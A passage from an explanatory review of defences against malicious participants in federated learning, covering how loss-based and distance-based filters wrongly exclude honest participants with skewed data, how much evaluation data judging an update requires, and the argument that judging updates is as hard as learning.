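| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 61.56 / 33.66 | 37.55 / 25.76 | 61.62 / 46.73 | 10.07 / 18.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 52.47 / 9.35 | 17.42 / 15.28 | 32.75 / 10.91 | 10.21 / 10.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 87.31 / 82.28 | 77.78 / 75.47 | 87.72 / 87.58 | 19.39 / 79.83 |
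| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 86.60 / 57.23 | 72.35 / 53.73 | 87.17 / 86.61 | 11.68 / 71.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 82.66 / 1.84 | 52.32 / 11.48 | 83.71 / 10.00 | 11.25 / 12.85 |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.92 / 97.18 | 95.77 / 86.85 | 98.08 / 98.15 | 95.47 / 92.33 |
| MNIST | 5 | 97.91 / 94.36 | 94.19 / 63.26 | 97.93 / 97.88 | 93.59 / 83.52 |
| MNIST | 8 | 96.81 / 32.39 | 67.88 / 18.39 | 96.89 / 39.28 | 14.11 / 14.08 |

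This comparison is demanding for FedGreed because an evaluator would not know in advance which of the five other rules would do best. The researchers also gave Krum and Multi-Krum the true number of malicious participants. Even so, FedGreed had the highest accuracy in all 18 tests with wrong labels, often by a wide margin. With eight malicious participants, where no rule that depends on an honest majority can be expected to work, its accuracy was still 82.66% on Fashion-MNIST under mild skew. Against noise under mild skew, it had the highest accuracy in seven of nine tests and was within 0.1 points of the best rule in the other two.

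Noise under strong skew was the exception. With three malicious participants on CIFAR-10, FedGreed fell to 10.15% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while Multi-Krum reached 23.83%. The gap was far larger on Fashion-MNIST, with 19.39% for FedGreed and 79.83% for Multi-Krum. In these cases a distance-based filter worked better than a loss-based one, even though skew also causes problems for distance-based filters.

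Kritharakis and colleagues trace the failure to FedGreed's modest guarantee, which depends on the best single participant. Under strong skew, even that participant may make very little progress. Its gradient can point well away from the average honest gradient and resemble random noise. A malicious model may then have about the same loss as the honest ones, so the server may select it. The error still has a theoretical limit, but one too high to rule out a useless model.

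They call this vulnerability rare. Yet FedGreed's accuracy fell below 20% in seven of the nine tests that combined noise with strong skew.

Cross-entropy may contribute to the problem because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that has learned nothing and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. An honest model trained on only two of the classes might classify those almost perfectly, but give the right answer a probability of only 0.0001 on images from the other eight. On an even mix of classes, its loss would be about 7.4, even though it is right on twice as many images. A filter that ranks by loss would rank the model that has learned nothing above the honest one. Accuracy figures alone do not show whether this happened in the experiments.

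Not all of these results fit the simple account that loss-based filters shut out unusual participants. Averaged over the three sets of attack-free runs, FedGreed matched the plain average to within about 0.3 points on every dataset at both levels of skew. On CIFAR-10 under strong skew, for instance, both reached about 50%.

Other filters lost accuracy in the FedGreed experiments even without an attack. Krum reached only about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong skew, and the median lost between five and six points on Fashion-MNIST. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the persistent loss of accuracy when distance-based and rank-based filters discard honest participants a "robustness tax".

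FedGreed probably avoided this cost because the server's test images covered all ten classes. Unlike the evaluator in the worked example, the server had examples of every class a participant held, however skewed that participant's data were. The final test used the same mix of images as the scoring, so it would not have shown harm to a participant whose data differed from the server's.

### How many honest updates filters exclude

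Shrestha and Joshi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, where they count the updates accepted and rejected by a filter that measures how each update changes accuracy on 1,000 evaluation images. An honest update from skewed data can lower accuracy when applied alone and still be useful in combination with others, so the filter does not reject every update that lowers accuracy. It rejects those whose effect on accuracy is far below the median for the same round. A separate test rejects updates that are unusually long or point away from the rest.

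The experiment used MNIST and 50 participants, ten of whom trained on wrong labels. Training ran for 100 rounds with ten participants in each, and the results are averages over five runs.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates rejected | 9.7% | 23.1% |
| Malicious updates accepted | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Final accuracy | 98.4% | 95.3% |

Both kinds of error more than doubled as the skew increased. Even without an attack, the filter rejected about a tenth of the updates at α = 0.5. Because the filter combines two tests, these figures do not show how many exclusions came from the accuracy test. Shrestha and Joshi also point out that overall rates do not show which honest participants were rejected, or whether those with the most skewed data were rejected most often.

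A version that excluded nobody but gave less weight to participants with low trust scores reached 96.4% at α = 0.1, slightly more than the filtered version. The filtered version also combined updates differently, so exclusion may not explain the whole difference. In the filtered runs, trust scores that had built up over many rounds separated honest from malicious participants almost completely, even under the stronger skew. A record of past behaviour can therefore expose an attacker who keeps sending bad updates, although an attacker who imitates an honest participant with unusual data would be harder to identify.

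### Which honest participants they exclude

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records whose updates three filters rejected. The training method was meant to help the participants whom the model serves worst. Each participant multiplies its update by its own current loss, so those with high losses have more influence. In each round, ten of the 100 honest participants took part alongside four malicious ones. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters and a set of news articles.

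The table below pools results from seven attacks over the first 300 rounds and gives the range across the four datasets. "High-loss" means the 20% of honest updates that came from participants with the highest losses.

| Filter | Basis for judging updates | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | Length | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA | Fit to a mixture of class gradients | 0–6% | 14–37% |
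| FUSE | Estimated scale and fit to class gradients | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

None of these filters ranks updates by the evaluator's loss, so the figures are only indirect evidence about loss-based filters. The H-nobs result is relevant because length is one of the two reasons an update can fail the condition above, and Zeno explicitly penalises length. Under the worst attack against it, H-nobs rejected 70% to 92% of the high-loss honest updates, depending on the dataset. The effect would probably be weaker in ordinary training, where participants do not scale up their updates when their losses are high.

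FUSE, the researchers' own method, can reject most malicious updates without shutting out these participants. It uses 20 trusted examples per class to calculate what an honest mixture of classes should look like, instead of comparing every participant with the average. On the news articles, however, it rejected none of the malicious updates from one disguised attack, but rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates. Sun and colleagues found that when malicious updates lay close to honest ones, FUSE tended to remove honest participants with the least typical mixtures of classes.

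Their results also give some support to the idea that exclusion happens late in training. Sun and colleagues report that all three filters rejected fewer high-loss participants early on, when honest participants' losses were still close together. For FUSE, they measured the share of high-loss participants' influence that remained after filtering. On CIFAR-10, this share was 99.8% over the first 300 rounds and 95.2% over the whole of training. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 98.5% and 94.3%. The share hardly changed on the handwritten characters and rose slightly on the news articles, from 90.1% to 91.4%.

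In another test, Sun and colleagues configured FUSE for four malicious participants when there were none, so it rejected four of the ten honest updates in every round. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, stayed the same on MNIST and rose by 0.9 on the handwritten characters, but high-loss participants kept only 53% to 79% of their influence. Someone looking only at average accuracy would have seen little sign that the filter was discarding so much honest work.

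*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a participant wrongly identified as an attacker may lose its reputation, its place in future projects and any payment for taking part. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of a robust version of federated averaging, acknowledges in its impact statement that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives.

### Effects on rare classes

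Filtering may harm participants with rare classes, but so may its absence. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured the F1 score for a minority class, which combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With plain averaging, the score was 0.722 without an attack and 0.030 under attack. With a robust rule, the score under attack was 0.393, so the defence preserved some of the model's ability to recognise the rare class. The rest of the drop could come from malicious influence, the suppression of honest updates, or both.

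*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that detection of rare network attacks worsened sharply as the share of malicious participants rose from 20% to 40%. The paper suggests that noise added for privacy scattered the honest updates about rare attacks, and that the robust rule then weakened them because they looked unusual. It presents this as an interpretation of one experimental set-up.

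Loss scoring can even help participants with unusual data. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) used it to choose which of 100 participants to invite to each round of training. The task was to recognise 15 classes of network traffic, and no participant was malicious. The server favoured participants whose past updates had done more to reduce its validation loss, but it continued to try others. This improved both accuracy and macro-F1, an average that gives rare and common classes equal weight, compared with random selection and two methods based on participants' own losses. It also needed up to 36% fewer rounds to reach 80% accuracy.

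Lakas and Ferrag argue that other methods do not select participants with rare but important classes often enough. Their result is consistent with the formula for class gradients, in which an update about a rare class gains credit when the evaluation data contain that class. Their set-up was also less severe than a filter, because a low score affected a participant's chance of being invited later but did not remove its current update from the average.

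## What evaluation data can and cannot reveal

A loss-based filter can detect that an update improves performance on a rare class only if its evaluation data contain enough examples of that class to distinguish a real change from chance. Collecting more examples from the same source reduces chance error, but it cannot add cases that the source doesn't cover.

### How many examples it takes to measure one model

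Suppose an evaluator tests a finished model on n random examples and counts the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the measured error rate is wrong by t or more. That chance is at most

2·exp(−2nt²).

For a margin of error t of 0.05 and a 0.05 chance of exceeding it, n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), so about 738 random examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the model's size, because each example contributes only a right or wrong answer. The examples must be new to the model, so a peer-to-peer participant that tests its model on its own training data gets no such guarantee.

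According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, guaranteeing a deep network's accuracy before training might take trillions of examples, so practitioners test trained models instead, which needs fewer examples.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. A margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 examples, and a margin of 0.1 point takes 1.8 million. Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 examples for ERR and LFR, for which the guaranteed margin is nearly 14 points.

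### How many it takes to judge one update

A filter has to detect the change an update makes, which is often far smaller than 5 points. But it can test the model with and without the update on the same examples, so differences in difficulty between examples largely cancel out.

Suppose an update corrects the model's answer in 0.3% of cases and spoils it in 0.2%. The error rate falls by 0.1 point, and the models with and without the update differ in correctness on 0.5% of cases. Each example scores +1 if the update corrects the answer, −1 if it spoils it and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is about 0.005, so its average over n examples has a standard error of √(0.005/n). For a change of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.005/0.001², or 20,000. A sample of that size would contain about 60 corrected answers and 40 spoiled ones. The difference between those counts typically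 varies by about 10 by chance, so a difference of 20 is barely distinguishable from chance.

Even with 20,000 examples, the measured change would be less than two standard errors about half the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. By that standard, this update would need about 39,000 examples.

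Without pairing, the evaluator would need far more examples. If both models had error rates near 10% and each was tested on a separate sample, it would take about 720,000 examples per model for the difference to reach two standard errors. How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers typical pairs of language models on a set of 164 programming problems, where pairing alone reduces the smallest detectable difference only from 11 points to 8. Two versions of a shared model that differ by one update usually have much more in common, so pairing should help more.

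With 100 examples, the update above would have a 61% chance of changing no answer from right to wrong or wrong to right, in which case the error rate would stay the same. Loss can reveal a small change with fewer examples than the error rate can. If an update lowers the loss by 0.001 on average, and the change varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.02, then with 1,600 examples the average change equals two standard errors. But a few confident mistakes can make the variation much larger. Zeno's batches of four examples give only a rough guide to small changes.

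The filter does little damage by misjudging one tiny update, but its mistakes can add up over many rounds. A malicious participant can keep sending slightly harmful updates, while the filter discards small honest improvements that would also have accumulated.

### Why reusing the examples weakens the test

These calculations assume that the evaluator chooses the models without looking at their results on the evaluation data. A filter breaks this assumption after the first round, because its past scores determine which updates enter the model that everyone trains next.

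Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that if an evaluator tests k models chosen independently of the data, the largest measurement error grows only as √(log k/n), where n is the number of examples. Testing 1,000 models instead of one raises the number of examples needed from 738 to about 2,120. If earlier results influence which models come next, the error can grow much faster, as √(k/n).

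Combining the models that happened to score well, much as a filter does, can produce errors this large. For example, if 1,000 models guess at random on yes-or-no questions and an evaluator tests them on 1,000 examples, roughly 500 will score above 50%. A majority vote among those models will be right on about 71% of the evaluation examples but only 50% of new ones. Each model did slightly better than chance on the evaluation examples by luck, and voting combined these small advantages.

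Ordinary training is probably much less vulnerable. Mania and colleagues studied 66 image classifiers that researchers had developed over years of testing on the same data. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models get the same examples right by luck, so testing another one adds less error. Successive versions of a shared model should be even more alike.

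A malicious participant, however, has a reason to exploit the reuse of evaluation data. It may be able to infer whether the server accepted its update by comparing the update with the next shared model, and gradually learn what passes. Drawing new examples each round, as Zeno does, makes this harder if the server has a large enough supply. Mania and colleagues also describe methods that add noise to the scores and allow quadratically more tests in the worst case.

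### Groups the data leave out

A group that makes up 1% of cases has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from 100 random examples. A sample of 738 will almost certainly include the group, but with only about seven examples. If the model fails on every member of the group, the overall error rate rises by at most 1 point, well within the 5-point margin. Measuring the group's own error rate to within 5 points takes 738 examples from that group, or about 73,800 from the whole population. The evaluator can avoid drawing such a large sample by seeking out members of the group, if it knows the group exists and has access to its data.

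More sampling does not help if the source never contains the group. A hospital that treats only adults will not collect children's records by waiting longer. It may measure the model's performance extremely precisely, but only on adults.

An evaluator whose data omits some kinds of cases can reject a useful update or accept a harmful one. Suppose children make up 1% of all cases and an honest update raises accuracy on them from zero to 80%, while lowering accuracy on adults by 0.1 point. Overall accuracy rises by 0.7 points, but an evaluator with only adult records measures a loss of 0.1 point and may reject the update. A malicious update could destroy the model's accuracy on children while improving it slightly on adults, and the same evaluator would measure a gain and accept it. A stricter threshold makes the evaluator more likely to reject the honest update, and loosening the threshold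 does not help it catch the malicious one.

### When an average hides a failure

Even evaluation data that include every group can mislead an evaluator who looks only at the overall error rate. Raynal and Troncoso's diabetes experiment, described earlier, is an extreme case. They divided 614 patient records at random among the participants. The two malicious participants sent updates intended to cancel out everyone else's and set all the model's parameters to zero. The final models matched the original study's best error rate, 32%, by predicting "no diabetes" for everyone.

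The error rate was therefore zero for people without diabetes and 100% for people with it, which averages to 50%, no better than guessing. The three defences in the experiment were distance-based and did not measure error, so the experiment does not show that a loss-based filter would have let the attack through. But an evaluator that knew only the overall error rate could not have told the final models apart from the best one in the original study.

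Cross-entropy would probably have been more informative than the error rate. A network whose parameters are all zero gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69. Giving every patient a 32% chance of diabetes would reduce the loss to 0.63 but leave the error rate at 32%.

Raynal and Troncoso also tested the three defences on a model that predicts steering angles for self-driving cars, with one malicious participant among eleven. Here the average error did reveal a problem, stalling at about 0.25 compared with 0.107 in the original study, although they trained for only a tenth as long. The individual predictions were more alarming because, with two of the defences, the model predicted an angle of zero for every photograph and would never have turned the car.

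Measuring error separately for each class would expose the diabetes failure immediately, but each class would then need enough examples of its own.

### Where evaluation data come from

A server can test updates on public data, ask participants to share some of their data, or ask participants to do the testing. Using public data doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, but *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) argues that a dataset collected by the server may miss the diversity of participants' data, and that clean data are often unavailable in privacy-sensitive applications. A malicious participant can also download a public dataset and check that its updates perform well on it.

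An evaluation set held by the server has one practical advantage, which is that the server can label its examples by group. *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) uses such a set to score each participant's model on fairness as well as performance. The server can then reduce the influence of a participant whose model treats groups unequally, but it can detect this only for groups that the set contains.

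Adding participants' data to the evaluation set can improve its coverage, but participants must then share records that collaborative training was supposed to keep private. Those with the rarest cases may have the most reason to refuse, because rare records are often easier to trace to a person. Whoever runs the server must also trust the participants who contribute, since a malicious one could supply mislabelled examples.

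If participants test models themselves, their data stay with them and the server gets results from many different datasets, but it has to trust the participants' reports. Showing one participant's update to another also creates a privacy risk, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an individual update, as Kabir and colleagues note.

### Voting on the shared model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, limit the privacy risk by asking participants to test only the combined model. Their concern is the backdoor, a targeted attack in which certain inputs trigger an answer of the attacker's choosing. In their main example, the model labels cars in front of a striped background as birds. The evaluators do not know which inputs trigger the wrong answer, so they look for side effects on ordinary examples. A round works as follows:

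1. The server chooses ten participants at random to train the model, and combines their updates into a new shared model. It can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides the individual updates even from the server.
2. It chooses ten participants at random as voters and sends them the new model together with a series of recently accepted ones.
3. For each class, every voter measures how many of its own examples from that class the model gets wrong, and how many other examples it wrongly assigns to the class. It calculates how these errors changed between each model and the next.
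4. The voter compares the latest change with the earlier ones, using a measure of how isolated a point is from its neighbours. If the latest change is more isolated than recent changes were on average, it votes to reject.
5. If the number of votes to reject reaches a set quorum, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

The test flags unusual changes, whether or not they are harmful, so a sudden improvement on a rare class could count against an honest update. Large changes are also normal early in training, so Andreina and colleagues caution against starting the vote too soon.

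Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, and on a large set of handwritten characters with 3,550 participants. The class skew was fairly mild (α = 0.9), and no voter held examples of the backdoor. The table covers the tests in which the server held the largest share of the data, and compares ten voters and a quorum of five against a server that judged alone. Andreina and colleagues call wrongful exclusion a false positive, the opposite of Raynal and Troncoso's usage.

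| Dataset | Past changes compared | Clean models rejected: voters / server | Backdoored models accepted: voters / server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7% / 19.3% | 10% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.1% / 11.4% | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0% / 15.8% | 60% / 0% |
| Characters | 10 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Characters | 20 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Characters | 30 | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |

With 20 past changes, the voters caught every backdoor and rejected few clean models. Part of their advantage over the server comes from voting. If each voter wrongly rejected 15% of clean models, and their mistakes were independent, at least five of ten voters would reject the same clean model only 1% of the time.

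The results depend heavily on the length of the history. With a history of ten changes, the method missed every backdoor in the handwriting test, and with 30 the voters missed most backdoors in the CIFAR-10 test. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results. Someone running a real system would not know which attack to tune the length for.

Another experiment used an attacker who knew the method and adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The voters still caught all these models in two of three CIFAR-10 settings and missed 11% in the other. The server alone missed one-third of them in two settings. This is good evidence for using varied private data, because an attacker cannot easily prepare for examples it has never seen.

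### Dishonest and mistaken voters

Those error rates do not account for voters who lie. A dishonest voter can deliberately accept a backdoored model or reject a clean one, and an honest voter with unusual data can do either by mistake. For some of the adjusted backdoors, only about half the voters noticed anything wrong. Andreina and colleagues calculate that the method can tolerate at most three dishonest voters out of ten if half the honest voters may be mistaken.

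Even three dishonest voters may be too many if honest voters also reject clean models by mistake. Suppose the three always vote to reject, and each of the seven honest voters wrongly rejects a clean model 15% of the time, as before. With a quorum of five, a clean model would be rejected whenever at least two honest voters made this mistake, which would happen in 28% of rounds. Lowering the quorum to four would make harmful models easier to reject, but it would raise the share of clean models rejected to 68%. Because the server chooses voters at random, there could also be more than three dishonest ones. If 20 of 100 participants were malicious, the ten voters would include four or more of them in 11% of rounds.

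Andreina and colleagues warn that a simple majority vote cannot work with heterogeneous data, since it makes no allowance for honest mistakes. Some later systems still use one. In *FIDELIS* (2025), participants vote on each individual update after testing how it changes the model's gradients, and the update needs more than half the votes. If 40% of voters were malicious and opposed an honest update, more than five-sixths of the honest voters would have to accept it, and an update based on unusual data might well fall short.

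Kabir and colleagues point out another problem with testing only the combined model. A single malicious update can cause the server to discard the whole round, including the honest work. If 20 of 100 participants attacked whenever the server chose them, only about one round in ten would contain no malicious update. In BaFFLe's main tests, the attacker acted only once every five rounds.

### Making participants' judgements comparable

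FLShield is designed to separate good updates from bad ones without showing anyone an individual update. The server averages groups of similar updates, or blends each update with others like it, and sends the resulting models to participants, who test them and report the change in loss for each class. The server discards reports that differ sharply from the rest, averages the remainder, and ranks each model by its result on its worst class. It then keeps the updates behind the best half of the models.

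Reporting by class makes honest participants easier to compare. In one test, half of each participant's examples came from a single class, which differed between groups of participants. Reports from different groups were almost as similar (average distance 0.0128) as reports from the same group (0.0126). An overall loss would have reflected each group's most common class much more strongly.

FLShield worked well when 40% of participants tried to make the model misclassify one type of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The model recognised 37% of the images in that class with plain averaging, and 84% with the version of FLShield that groups updates. That is slightly more than the 82% achieved by removing all the malicious updates and no others. Kabir and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of honest updates that do not generalise well. Those could include updates from participants with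 unusual data, especially because the ranking penalises a model for its worst class.

Class-by-class reports also cannot make up for missing test data. A participant with too few examples of a class leaves that result blank, and the server estimates it from the other reports. This works if another participant has examples of the class, but if no honest tester does, the estimate contains no real evidence about it.

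*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for peer-to-peer participants to check one another's suspicions about backdoors. Each participant searches for a small visual pattern that makes an incoming model give a particular answer. On its own, this search wrongly flags many honest models, because a neighbour whose data come mostly from one class pushes the model towards that class. The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the backdoor is real, different participants find similar patterns, whereas the patterns from false alarms look random and rarely match.

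This cross-check reduced the attack's success rate from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within 5 points of a defence that was given the attackers' identities. It must require more confirmations than dishonest neighbours could supply to frame an honest sender, and there must be enough honest neighbours to confirm each real backdoor. The neighbours checking an update must also all look for the same hidden pattern. A general rise in loss has no such pattern, so participants with different data can honestly disagree about whether an update is harmful.

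## The argument that judging updates is as hard as learning

At the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Raynal and Troncoso argued that an evaluator able to judge updates reliably has little left to learn from them. In the abstract of the published paper, they write that they prove this for both loss-based and distance-based filters, and conclude that such filters are unsuitable for medicine or self-driving cars. They were more cautious in the abstract of their 2024 preprint, where they described a conflict with learning only for loss-based filters and objected that distance-based ones cannot reliably identify malicious updates. The preprint supports the argument with two theorems and a sketch of each proof.

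### Two games

Cryptographers often define security with a game in which a player tries to do something a secure system should make impossible. Raynal and Troncoso define one game for judging updates and another for learning. In both, 𝒟 stands for the range of cases the model should handle, and S for the player's own data, drawn from 𝒟.

In the judging game, called R-IND for robustness indistinguishability, a challenger obtains one benign update and one malicious one, then shows the player one of them. The player has to decide which kind it is. It may have extra information, such as the other updates from the same round, but it can calculate the filter's score, R(θ; S), only on its own data, S. It calls the update θ benign if the score is below a threshold δ. The player's "advantage" is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right.

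In this analysis of loss-based filters, an update counts as malicious if R(θ; 𝒟) > δ and benign if R(θ; 𝒟) < δ. The filter would therefore always classify updates correctly if the player could calculate the score on every case in 𝒟. Any mistake must come from the difference between S and 𝒟.

In the learning game, L-EUF, the player has to produce a model m using only S. It wins if

E[ℓ(m)] − min E[ℓ(m*)] < ε,

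where ℓ is the loss, E is the average over 𝒟, and the minimum is over all the models m* that the player could have chosen. The model's average loss must therefore be within ε of the lowest possible.

Learning potential is the increase in the player's advantage in this second game when it can also use another participant's data S′:

Adv(ε; S ∪ S′, 𝒟) − Adv(ε; S, 𝒟).

For example, a hospital that would succeed 30% of the time with its own records and 90% of the time with everyone's has a learning potential of 0.6.

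### Why a good judge has little to learn

The theorem for loss-based filters is that a player's advantage in the learning game is proportional to its advantage in the judging game. The proof sketch has two parts.

The first part shows that a participant with representative data can do well at both games. It uses the textbook definition, in which S is ε/2-representative if every model under consideration has a loss on S within ε/2 of its loss on 𝒟. A participant with such data can score any update accurately and can train a good model by choosing the model with the lowest loss on S. If ε is 0.1 and the best possible model has a loss of 0.20 on 𝒟, that model's loss on S is at most 0.25. The model that the participant chooses has a loss on S no higher than that, so its loss on 𝒟 is at most 0.30. This is within 0.1 of the best, so the participant has little to gain from anyone else.

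The second part of the argument considers a participant that could learn a lot from someone else's data S′. According to Raynal and Troncoso, the participant's own data S must then fail to represent some part of 𝒟 that S′ covers. Scores calculated on S are a poor measure of how an update affects that part, so the participant cannot reliably tell benign updates from malicious ones there. As the gap between the two datasets grows, the participant could learn more from S′ but becomes worse at judging updates.

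The same reasoning applies to a server with its own evaluation data. If those data are good enough for reliable filtering, the server could train a model on them and give it to the participants, who would gain nothing by sending updates.

### The theorem for distance-based filters

Raynal and Troncoso object to distance-based filters because an update within the permitted distance δ of the reference point may still be harmful. An attacker can also reach a distant target in small steps. If the target lies 40 units from the current model and δ is 1, about 40 accepted steps in the same direction are enough.

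A participant could avoid this problem if it could distinguish benign from malicious updates perfectly. By their theorem, such a participant would have nothing to learn from others, because it could generate candidate updates itself and keep the benign ones until it had a good model. A participant with something to learn therefore cannot judge perfectly, so a clever enough attacker can get a harmful update past its filter.

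They also used MNIST to test the three filters and the attack from their diabetes experiment, with 20 participants, two of them malicious. When the honest participants had dissimilar data, their accuracy did not improve under any of the filters, but their models still moved towards the attackers' target. When they had similar data, their models learned but also drifted towards the target, though more slowly. The attack is demanding because it assumes that the malicious participants see the honest updates before sending their own, or can estimate them from earlier rounds.

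### A test on handwritten digits

Raynal and Troncoso tested the argument about loss-based filters separately, using ten honest participants and MNIST. Nine participants each had between 5% and 15% of the training images, covering all ten digits. The tenth was the evaluator, and the researchers repeated the training while varying how much data it had. In one series, the evaluator had only zeros at first, then zeros and ones, and so on up to all ten digits. In the other, it had a random sample that grew from 0.1% of the training images to 1%, 10% and eventually all of them.

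The evaluator judged the other participants' updates with RD-SVM and ERR. The researchers compared its decisions with those it would have made using all of MNIST, including images that no participant had. They measured learning potential as the difference in accuracy between a model trained on all participants' data and one trained only on the evaluator's.

As the evaluator got more data, its learning potential fell and its decisions improved. With a random 10% of the training images, about what each participant would have if all ten shared the data equally, it wrongly accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under ERR. It did worse when it had images of only a few digits. With two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful, though this is a share of accepted updates, while the earlier figures are shares of harmful updates.

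The evaluator's decisions improved gradually with larger random samples, but when the researchers added one digit at a time, accuracy rose sharply only at about eight digits. Having more examples of the same digits seems to be a poor substitute for having examples of the missing ones. The results were similar when the researchers gave the evaluation data to a server instead.

These results fit the argument, but they don't show that the ability to judge limits the ability to learn, or the reverse. More data improves both judging and local training, so the two would improve together in this test even if neither depended on the other.

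The error rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of danger, because they give equal weight to an update that ruins the model and one that raises the loss by a tiny amount. Ten per cent of the training set is 6,000 images, and a small network trained on that many usually recognises well over 90% of the digits. The evaluator therefore had little left to learn at that point, yet it accepted about a third of the harmful updates. Many of its mistakes probably concerned updates with almost no effect, which are the hardest to judge.

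None of the updates the researchers counted as malicious came from a malicious participant. Raynal and Troncoso argue that an attacker who designed updates to avoid detection would succeed more often than honest participants did by accident. That is likely, although an attacker also has to do noticeable damage, and larger effects are easier to detect.

### Checking a model takes less data than finding one

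The first part of the proof shows that representative data are sufficient for judging updates, but the argument holds only if they are also necessary. The textbook definition of representative data requires accurate scores for every possible model at once. Training needs this because it searches all those models for the one with the lowest loss, but a filter needs accurate scores only for the updates it receives.

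Suppose a task involves 10,000 equally common kinds of case, each with a yes-or-no answer that reveals nothing about the others. A participant with 738 random examples has seen about 7% of the kinds. If it trains alone, it has to guess the rest and gets about 46% of all cases wrong. But by the earlier calculation, 738 new examples are enough to measure a given model's error rate to within 5 points. The participant can therefore easily distinguish a model that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 20% of the time, even though it has too few examples to learn most of the task itself.

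Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, gives general formulas for both tasks. They use the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way, so d is 10,000 in the example above. Assume that some model in the class is always right. Apart from constant factors, the number of examples needed to learn a model with an error rate below ε, with a probability p of failure, is

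(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p))/ε.

Checking whether a given model's error rate is above ε or below ε/2 takes only ln(1/p)/ε examples, a number that does not depend on d. With d = 1,000 and both ε and p equal to 0.1, learning takes about 1,000 times as many examples as checking.

The theory of such checks is called PAC verification. As *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains, a PAC verification protocol lets a verifier learn with the help of a powerful but untrusted party, using fewer labelled examples than it would need alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) presents such protocols for certain classes of yes-or-no functions. The verifier has to establish that a model is close to the best one possible, which is harder than measuring the model's error rate. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) cites a lower bound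 of about √d/ε² examples for some classes, whereas learning alone generally takes about d/ε². When d is 10,000, the bound allows the verifier to use up to 100 times fewer examples, though the number it needs still grows with d.

Still, a small random sample reveals broad damage much better than narrow damage. If a malicious update spoiled the answers for ten of the 10,000 kinds of case, there would be a 48% chance that none of the 738 examples belonged to those kinds. Raynal and Troncoso write that a filter should ideally measure the model's largest error on any case in 𝒟, which they acknowledge is impossible to calculate. Judging by that standard would be about as hard as learning, because the evaluator would need to know the right answer to every case. Their argument is therefore strongest where a single wrong answer could be disastrous, and weaker where participants mainly want good average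 performance.

### Gaps in the theorems

The example with 10,000 kinds of case also contradicts the claim that the two advantages are proportional, because the participant has a large advantage in judging broad differences between models but almost none in learning. The proof sketch shows that representative data help with both games, which doesn't establish a fixed ratio between the advantages. Raynal and Troncoso use "proportional" loosely elsewhere too. In one version of the preprint, they describe the rate of wrongful acceptance as inversely proportional to learning potential, and in another as proportional to it, although they report the same results in both. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) gives a more precise result for a related problem. It proves tight lower bounds on how much robustness reduces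 accuracy when nobody attacks.

The distance theorem has a different weakness, because it rules out only perfect judgement. It implies that some risk always remains, but it puts no lower limit on the harm done by the updates a filter lets through, so the remaining risk could be too small to matter.

The amount of harm may depend on details that the two games leave out, such as where malicious participants sit in a peer-to-peer network. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, cite the theoretical limits of filtering only in passing, but they show that position matters. In one test with participants arranged in a ring, a backdoor affected participants near its source and faded further away. Carefully chosen positions made attacks more damaging even when honest participants used robust rules. With a central server, position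 makes no difference, because any harmful update that gets through reaches everyone in the next round.

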